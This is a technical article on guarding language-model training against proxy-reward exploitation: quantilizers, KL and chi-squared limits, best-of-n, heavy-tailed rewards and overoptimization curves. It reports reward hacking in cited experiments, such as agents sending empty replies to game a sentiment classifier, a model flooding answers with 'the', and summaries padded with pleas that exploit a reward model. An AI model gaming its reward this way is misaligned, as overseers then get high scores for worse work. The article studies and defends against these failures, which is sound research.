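They also don't explain why average reward in published training runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does produce this pattern in a simple case. If U follows a normal distribution under π₀ with standard deviation σ, the reweighting raises the average of U by σ²/τ and moves the policy σ²/(2τ²) nats from π₀. The gain is therefore σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. No policy at that distance can gain more in U, but this doesn't determine how V changes.

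### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a stricter kind of limit. A quantilizer ranks actions by U, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution, and samples an action from that fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in the base distribution.

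MIRI's example is a system meant to cure cancer. Its proxy might give a high score to reducing cancer by making people die of something else first. People almost never try this, so a quantilizer based on human actions is unlikely to choose it. Another concern is that an agent that accepts any plan above some score might build a maximizer to do its work. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer will rarely do this if its base distribution rarely includes it.

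The guarantee has a short proof. The actions that survive the cut have a total base probability of q, so dividing their probabilities by q makes them add up to one. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier. (An action that straddles the cut gains less.) Let c(y) be any hidden cost that U leaves out, provided it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × Σ π₀(y) c(y),

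where Q is the quantilizer's distribution and π₀ is the base. A top-10% quantilizer thus has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a top-1% quantilizer at most 100 times. If one base action in a million does $100,000 of hidden damage and the rest do none, the base distribution costs 10 cents per action on average. A top-1% quantilizer costs at most $10.

The bound holds even if an adversary chose the hidden costs, so the designer doesn't need to know what they are. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average U with the same guarantee. A policy that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as the starting policy does would break the bound if that action carried all the cost. Under this cap, a policy gets the highest average U by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

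### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so a worse base gives a weaker guarantee. If exploits make up 1% of the base and have the highest scores, a top-1% quantilizer chooses only exploits. A model trained on text about cheating may be a worse base than the behavior of a careful professional. Even rare exploits can matter at scale, since a system that exploits once in 10,000 answers produces 100,000 exploits in a billion answers.

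The base distribution can also change in response to the selection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers a bonus if their students' test scores pass a threshold, instead of paying more for every extra point. Good teachers could then expect to pass without teaching to the test. The reply was that quantilization is more like hiring at random from the teachers above a threshold, which works if the pool contains a fixed amount of counterfeit performance. If all the teachers exploit the test as far as they can, there may be no such limit.

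Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and quantilizes each one with q = 0.5. No token becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular text can become up to 2^1,000 times more likely. To keep the original guarantee, the designer has to quantilize whole texts or plans instead of individual tokens. Similarly, many training updates can together move a policy far from its starting point, even if each one stays within a KL limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes such a per-update limit as part of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

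The proof also requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses what happens without this condition. Suppose 99% of base actions are worth 1 more than their proxy scores, and the other 1% are worth 99 less. The average error is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the bad actions have the highest proxy scores, a top-1% quantilizer selects only those, so every action it takes is worth 99 less than its score, and the hidden benefits of the other actions no longer offset the loss.

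Carey extends Taylor's bound to cases where hidden benefits have a known maximum. If both hidden benefits and hidden costs can be arbitrarily large, he proves that only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden costs have a maximum but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee, depending on how large the costs can be. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks probably have unlimited effects in both directions, because ordinary actions can have enormous unforeseen consequences.

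Choosing q is difficult even when all the conditions hold, because a smaller q increases both average U and the possible hidden cost. If k is the expected hidden cost under the base distribution, the guaranteed value of V is the quantilizer's average U minus k/q. The table shows this guaranteed value when U follows a standard normal distribution under the base distribution.

| q | Average U | Guaranteed V if k = 0.01 | Guaranteed V if k = 0.1 |
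|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 | −1.07 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |

A q of about 3% gives the best guarantee if k is 0.01. If k is instead 0.1, a q of about 3% guarantees less than imitation, and the best q is about 18%. The designer has to estimate k without a measure of the harms that the proxy leaves out, so an error of this size is easy to make.

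Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but its proxy rewards being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot should travel forward and stay up, but its proxy rewards leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts, and compared them with an agent trained to imitate all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

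The reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy in every task and got less true reward than the quantilizers. The top-1% quantilizer clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, because the hidden effect there could only reduce the true reward. Even that guarantee assumes exact access to the base distribution, whereas Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 10% was 38 games. These results support quantilizing over maximizing when the proxy is bad, but they are weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitation.

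### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

The two kinds of limit can affect the same exploit very differently. Suppose the exploit has a probability of one in a million under the starting policy. A top-1% quantilizer makes it at most 100 times as likely, so its probability is at most one in 10,000. Every output the quantilizer keeps is 100 times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

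Now consider any policy within 4.6 nats of the starting policy, with no cap on individual outputs. The cheapest way to raise the exploit's probability from p to a is to shrink the probabilities of all other outputs in the same proportion. The KL divergence is then

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million and a = 0.38, this is 0.38 × ln 380,000 + 0.62 × ln 0.62, or 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58 nats. The exploit can therefore have a probability of about 38%, 3,800 times the quantilizer's maximum.

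The difference arises because KL divergence averages logarithms, and logarithms grow slowly. Making an output 380,000 times likelier adds only 2.8 times as much to the divergence per use as making it 100 times likelier, and the policy uses the exploit in only 38% of its answers, behaving as before in the rest. For the same reason, an exploit's rarity gives little protection under a KL limit. If the exploit starts at one in a billion, the quantilizer's maximum falls to one in 10 million, but a policy within 4.6 nats can still exploit about 25% of the time. In general, under a KL limit of K nats, an exploit with starting probability p can reach a probability of at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

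Best-of-n, like the quantilizer, limits how much likelier any output can become. It can return an output only if that output appears among the n draws. For an output with probability p under the starting policy, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np, so no output becomes more than n times likelier. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same ratio to bound the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy. The ratio also shows that if a model nearly always gives the same answer, drawing more samples barely changes the policy, so the usual formula for best-of-n overstates the KL divergence.

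| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Most that any output's probability can multiply | Highest probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top-1% quantilizer | 4.6 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 271 | 4.6 | 271 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Any policy within 4.6 nats | 4.6 | No fixed limit | 38% |

The best policy under a KL penalty can reach the worst case of 38% if all ordinary outputs have the same score and the exploit scores about 13.3τ more. If scores instead follow a normal distribution and the exploits are the top-scoring millionth of outputs, the best policy at 4.6 nats exploits about 4% of the time, which is still roughly 400 times the quantilizer's maximum. Whether a real training run gets near these figures also depends on whether it finds the exploit.

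A KL penalty does limit how much likelier each output can become if the proxy reward has a maximum. Suppose no output can score more than R above the starting policy's average, Ū. Z is at least exp(Ū/τ), because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so no output is more than exp(R/τ) times likelier under π* than under the starting policy. With R = 1 and τ = 0.2, the limit is a factor of about 150. With τ = 0.1, it is about 22,000, and the one-in-a-million exploit could reach a probability of 2.2%. Limiting the reward can therefore give a KL penalty some of the protection of a quantilizer, but only if τ is large enough compared with the range of scores. This protection disappears if the reward has no maximum, especially when its errors are heavy-tailed.

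The protection also disappears if the penalty applies to single actions instead of the whole distribution. Carey considers agents that put all their probability on the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the chosen action's probability rises by an infinite factor and the possible loss has no limit.

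### Goldilocks' Law

These bounds limit the harm optimization can do, but they don't show that it does any good. In their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues prove that it can. Their agent starts with an even mixture of the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that mixture. They call λ optimization pressure, and it plays the role of 1/τ. The solution is again the starting mixture reweighted by an exponential of the proxy reward.

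The theorem applies if the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true reward. For any limit on how many bits of information about V the proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected V above contemporary value, the level reached by acting blindly. Maximizing the same proxy outright could still end in catastrophe.

In the proof, as the pressure λ increases from zero, the average V of the reweighted policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under that policy. Marklund and colleagues choose the proxy U to be V times a small positive number, plus independent noise. At λ = 0, the covariance is that small number times the variance of V across the mixture, averaged over environments. This is positive, so a little pressure helps. Making the number smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as one likes, but it also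 slows the initial improvement.

The covariance rule also holds for a language model and a real reward model, and it shows when further optimization starts to lower average V. In the earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and an exploit, the covariance starts out positive because good answers have higher U and higher V than ordinary ones. As τ falls, the exploit's share grows and the covariance shrinks. The covariance reaches zero near τ = 1.8, when only about 0.015% of answers are exploits. Average V peaks there at about 1.15 and then falls.

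Theorem 3 shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it gives no method for choosing them, and the λ that reaches that peak depends on V. Its proxy is also unusually favorable, because the errors are noise unrelated to V. A real reward model could have a negative covariance with V under the starting policy, and then even the slightest pressure would lower V. The improvement may also be tiny, and contemporary value is a low standard to beat. To set a useful limit for a real model, developers need data on how V changes as the model moves away from the starting policy.

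## When can a proxy be exploited at a small distance?

If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying very close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved this for language models trained with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call it catastrophic Goodhart because the true reward, V, need not improve at all.

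### How a rare output buys a huge score

Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and build a policy that scores above it slightly more often than the starting policy does, but otherwise behaves the same. If the starting policy scores above t with probability p and the new policy does so with probability a, the earlier formula for making a rare exploit more likely gives a KL divergence of about a ln(a/p) − a when a is small.

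Suppose the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t for t ≥ 1. Scores above 1,000,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 0.1% gives a KL divergence of 0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats. These outputs have an average score of 2,000,000, so the policy's average rises from 2 to about 2,000. With higher thresholds, the same gain requires less and less divergence.

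| Threshold t | Starting probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion billion | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

The distance a policy must move to produce a high-scoring output more often depends on the logarithm of that output's rarity. Here, multiplying the threshold t by 10 multiplies the score by 10 but adds only 4.6 to that logarithm. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so each unit of extra average score requires about the same distance at any threshold. With a normal tail, it grows roughly as t²/2, so each unit requires more distance as t rises. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and 0.1% of the probability moves above t, the average score rises by 0.72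 per nat at t = 5, 0.22 at t = 10 and 0.10 at t = 20. Under this distribution, no policy within 0.02 nats of the starting policy can raise the average score by more than 0.2.

This half of the result requires the proxy reward, U, to have a heavy tail and a finite average under the starting policy, but the error need not be independent of V. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V is light-tailed, its average returns to the starting value as the KL divergence shrinks to zero, so the optimization is wasted rather than harmful. But if V has a heavy tail of losses, a policy can greatly lower average V while its KL divergence stays small. If the outputs above the threshold were each worth −1,000,000, the policy in the example would lose 1,000 of average V at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

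### What light tails guarantee

For the other half, Kwa and colleagues write U as V plus an error. They assume that the error is independent of V, both are light-tailed, V has no maximum and U varies continuously. Average V under the best policy then rises without limit as the penalty coefficient τ falls towards zero.

The best policy's reweighting factor, exp(U/τ), explains why, since it equals exp(V/τ) × exp(error/τ). Because the error is independent of V, its factor has no effect on how V is distributed, so V ends up exactly where it would have been had V itself been the reward. If V is standard normal at the start, its average is 1 at τ = 1 and 10 at τ = 0.1, however large the error. The error makes the policy travel further for the same V, but it doesn't lower V. (For τ to go all the way to zero, the tails must be thinner than every exponential, as normal tails are. With an exponential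 tail, the best policy stops existing at some positive τ.)

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of V. For example, a reward model that overrates flattery makes its biggest errors on answers that are worse than they look. Weaker conditions that seem sufficient often fail, as in the earlier example where unbiased noise appears only when V is middling.

### The tails of real reward models

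To find out which half applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but a standard tail estimate was compatible with a light tail.

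Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran a search that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored about 2.2, but Llama would produce that text with a probability of only around e^−1,340. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. By comparison, if Llama's ordinary scores are normally distributed, a policy at the same distance could gain about five standard deviations.

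This is good evidence against a smooth heavy tail in these two models. With a 1/t² tail, the highest of 30,000 scores would typically be around 200. But the samples would miss a separate group of exploits whose total probability was one in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10 to the power of 2,000 possible texts. Light tails also don't show that error is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues note that true quality has fallen in other experiments with reward models, and they think this is probably because error and V are dependent. By their account, the KL penalty therefore can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

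Future rewards may be heavy-tailed. A program that exploits a bug in a physics simulator can score thousands of times the normal amount, and financial returns are heavy-tailed even without exploits. Developers can remove the tail by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, whose reward would not change as gains or losses grew beyond that range.

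They also produced the failure artificially. In simulated best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536, V kept rising when the error was normal. When the error came from a lognormal or Student t distribution, V usually rose until n was between a hundred and a thousand, then fell. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, V never rose noticeably. They also trained Pythia 1B by reinforcement learning, adding to its reward a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a small, fixed divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. By the end, it was filling its answers with the word, and the proxy reward had passed a billion.

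### Whether training would find such a policy

In the comments on a LessWrong version of the result, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, one reader disputed the claim that nobody could detect such a policy by watching it act. The reader argued that the model would have to produce some of the extreme outputs during training to learn the policy, and scores that large would be easy to spot. The author agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that, under future training methods, a system might work out how to get an extreme reward without ever having tried it, or people might not be able to inspect the rewards.

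The objection is strong against the most extreme cases. In the 1/t² example, a run that samples ten million answers has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing even one score above a million, but it should produce about one above 3,200. Moving 1% of the probability onto outputs that high shifts the policy only about 0.1 nats from its starting point and raises the average score from 2 to about 66. Limited exploration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and developers would have to look at their outliers to notice it. The experiment with "the" also shows that training can gradually reach outputs the starting policy would almost never write.

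Another commenter asked what happens if V and the error are both heavy-tailed. The reply was that average V could do anything, since a KL limit hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. The commenter concluded that without independence nobody can predict whether Goodhart's law will be catastrophic, harmless or even beneficial. The theorems don't settle which tail is heavier for typical proxies, but the author expected it to be the error's, partly because proxies so often fail unless people keep correcting them. The author allowed that a continually updated reward model as capable as the policy might be different.

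### When the starting policy is an imitation

A KL limit can also fail with a bounded reward and no heavy tail, because language models start from imitations of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can be close to an imitation but far from the person it imitates. Suppose people never take some harmful action and the imitation takes it once in 1,000 times. This mistake adds only 0.001 nats to the imitation's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts what people do. A policy identical to the imitation is zero nats from it but infinitely far from the people, since it does something they never do.

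Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. For any such hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts that people will follow a plan with near-maximal reward. If describing the event and the plan makes the second hypothesis's program Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the first's. Past data can't separate the two, because they have made the same predictions so far. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the high-reward plan for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.69Δ nats, or about 21 nats if Δ is 30. More data on people helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that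 this happens extraordinarily slowly.

Nobody can build this imitator, and the theorem assumes an agent good enough to find near-optimal plans. To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the agent's starting policy. The agent's reward was the score a small sentiment classifier gave the student's replies for positivity. They designed the agent to keep its KL divergence from the starting policy to at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

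The agents, acting as teachers, learned to send empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, which the classifier rated as neutral. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty replies, so continuing to send them added little KL divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the agents with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time, and over those with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so a low KL divergence per token gives little assurance against this kind of exploitation.

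Moving 10 nats is enough to raise a pattern's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps replying with silence, so the agents had probably moved more than 10 nats from real people. The experiment supports the claim that switching to a simple pattern adds to a model's distance from its starting point once, and that continuing the pattern adds almost nothing. The harm was minor, though, and the experiment doesn't show that high-reward plans are simple in general.

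One proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the person. But there is no practical way yet to build such an imitator for a large language model, and keeping an agent close to human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass people.

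### Charging more for rare outputs

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages how many times likelier each of the new policy's outputs has become, then subtracts one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so making a rare output a million times likelier raises χ² far more than it raises KL divergence. In the worked example with a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, but χ² is about a million.

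The next table compares several limits, each just loose enough to allow a top-1% quantilizer. For each limit, it gives the highest probability an exploit can reach if it starts at one in a million. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved, regardless of how rare the outputs it moved to were.

| Limit | Highest probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.99 | 99% |
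| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| χ² of 99 | 1% |
| No output more than 100 times likelier | 0.01% |

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is limited in its total variation distance from its starting policy, it raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy, even if the starting policy is perfectly trustworthy. They therefore reject total variation as the measure of distance.

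In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) connect χ² to true reward. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with V on the starting policy's behavior, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until V is lower than at the start. In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speed usually means shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the highway go faster.

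Their guarantee follows from the correlation. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their starting averages, and let r be their correlation under the starting policy. The combination U − rV then has variance 1 − r². Within a given χ², the average of any quantity can move by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so the gain in U minus r times the gain in V is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives

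gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

At r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the largest possible gain in U is one standard deviation, and a policy that achieves it gains at least 0.5 in V. If the policy gains only half a standard deviation in U, the bound falls to −0.125 and no longer guarantees a gain in V. When r = 0.8, whatever the distance, the bound guarantees a gain in V only if the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest gain in U possible at that distance.

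This answers the extremal argument, because agreement on ordinary outputs gives a guarantee about optimized ones. But r is hard to measure. In the earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and a one-in-a-million exploit worth −100, a designer who checked a few hundred answers would find that U and V agree perfectly. The designer would then estimate r = 1, for which the formula requires no limit. The exploit lowers the true correlation to about 0.94, but the designer would need to sample around a million answers to see the exploit.

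The bound also requires U to have a finite variance. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and moving a billionth of the probability onto scores above a trillion adds about 3,000 to the average at a χ² of only 1. A quantilizer's cap on each output's probability still works in this case.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the limit to compare the two policies' occupancy, which is how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares their choices in each situation, but over a long task, small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same for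 a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, because it has no later situations to reach.

They tested both changes in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment, in a small grid world with a tomato-watering robot, and with a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
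|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as actions | 9.17 |

Every limit did far better than no limit. Limiting occupancy instead of actions helped most with glucose, where limits on actions failed to improve on the starting policy. Using χ² instead of KL mattered much less, except in the tomato world. For the chatbot, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, but the KL runs varied by 0.27. These figures also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure V couldn't identify that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found that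 χ² and occupancy limits worked over a wider range of strengths, which may be the more useful advantage.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) also arrived at χ², but they started from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They proved that the method's KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. Their χ² version changes one line of the algorithm.

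### Best-of-n and pessimistic selection

Best-of-n works well only if n is well chosen. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse it using ε, the reward model's typical (root mean square) error on the starting policy's outputs. Best-of-n makes each output at most n times likelier, so the average squared error grows at most n-fold, and the typical error grows from ε to at most √n × ε. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the typical error can reach 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n loses true reward at about this rate.

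If n is too small, the sample may contain no good answers. How large n must be depends on coverage, which measures how readily the starting policy produces the answers of some better policy. Coverage equals one plus the χ² divergence of the better policy from the starting one. Even with the ideal n, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lowest achievable loss is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring other factors, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

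Their alternative subtracts (τ/2) × χ² from the average proxy reward. The best policy then multiplies each output's probability by (U − λ)/τ, or by zero if U is below λ, where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This multiplier increases linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it increases exponentially. If no score is more than 1 above the starting average and τ = 0.1, no output becomes more than 11 times as likely, compared with a limit of about 22,000 times for KL. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it treats high scores as less reliable on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces.

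In the earlier three-answer example, replacing the KL penalty with the χ² penalty at τ = 0.5 raises average V from −97.5 to 1.28, because the exploit gets only 0.002% of the probability. With the χ² penalty, average V reaches 1.99 at τ = 0.1 and stays above its starting value of 1.10 until τ falls below about 0.001. The improvement depends on the exploit's score of 10. If that score were in the millions, the exploit would get most of the probability even at τ = 0.1.

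To apply the rule without retraining, the algorithm draws a large sample, estimates λ from it and accepts each output with a probability proportional to its weight. Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate without favoring high-proxy outputs more strongly, so a developer can use more computation without weakening the guarantee. Choosing τ still requires a rough estimate of ε and of the coverage.

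Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 8,192 draws per question. On school mathematics with the language model Phi-3-Mini and their smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.9%. With their largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences elsewhere weren't significant either. Pessimism helped most with the worst reward model, mostly by avoiding a loss of accuracy.

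### Work from 2026 on what to limit

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family of distances that includes several of those above. Each has an order, a number that sets how heavily it counts large increases in probability. The divergence becomes KL divergence as the order approaches 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability increases, which is what a quantilizer limits.

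They prove that limits with orders above 1 keep average proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL limit fails. That class includes tails that fall like e^(−√t) but not power laws such as 1/t². In their experiments, with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, the proxy agreed better with a stronger reward model under higher orders than under KL. But a finite proxy reward doesn't mean a high V, and a high order also makes it harder to learn good answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

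When a reward only marks answers as accepted or rejected, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so correct answers and accepted exploits keep their original ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training with little penalty suppressed the exploits by itself. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty would help if the starting ratio of correct answers to exploits were better than the one training leads to.

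Some researchers therefore try to steer training towards outputs the reward model scores accurately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes steep slopes in the training objective, on the theory that a reward model is more accurate where the objective is flat. The method beat a KL penalty in several language-model experiments, including one where it stopped a model from exploiting an AI judge of mathematics answers. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental.

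Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, so it rates answers low when it can't predict their quality well. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty let the policy move far from its starting point, and its answers got much worse.

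## How does true quality change as a model moves away from its starting policy?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, then had people judge the summaries. They trained the starting policy to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. By varying the strength of the penalty, they produced models at a range of distances from the starting policy.

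Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Models that had moved a little from the starting policy wrote better summaries than it did. As the models moved further, labelers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse even though their scores kept rising.

One of these models had moved about 250 nats from its starting policy, or more than 5 nats for every token of a summary. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other published samples follow much the same template, with three question marks in the middle and a "pls" near the end, whether the post was about a landlord or a girlfriend, but they still convey roughly what the post was about.

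The pleas for help probably exploit a flaw that also appears in ordinary summaries. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers weren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the pointless question about two times in three, while a larger one made this mistake about a quarter of the time. (They had trained the 250-nat model against an earlier reward model of the smaller size.)

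OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written summaries. Quality therefore peaked near the upper end of the scores that human writing gets, where we would expect trouble from extremal Goodhart.

The reward model was also less reliable on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs from the starting policy and 62.3% of pairs from the trained model. But the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so some of the drop may be because the trained model's summaries were harder to tell apart.

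### A larger reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve for many reward models would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They defined the true reward, V, as this model's score, which they could compute for any answer.

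They had a language model write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions and labeled the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

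In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let V be the average gold score, measured so that the starting policy's average is zero. The curves they fitted were

V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

V = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

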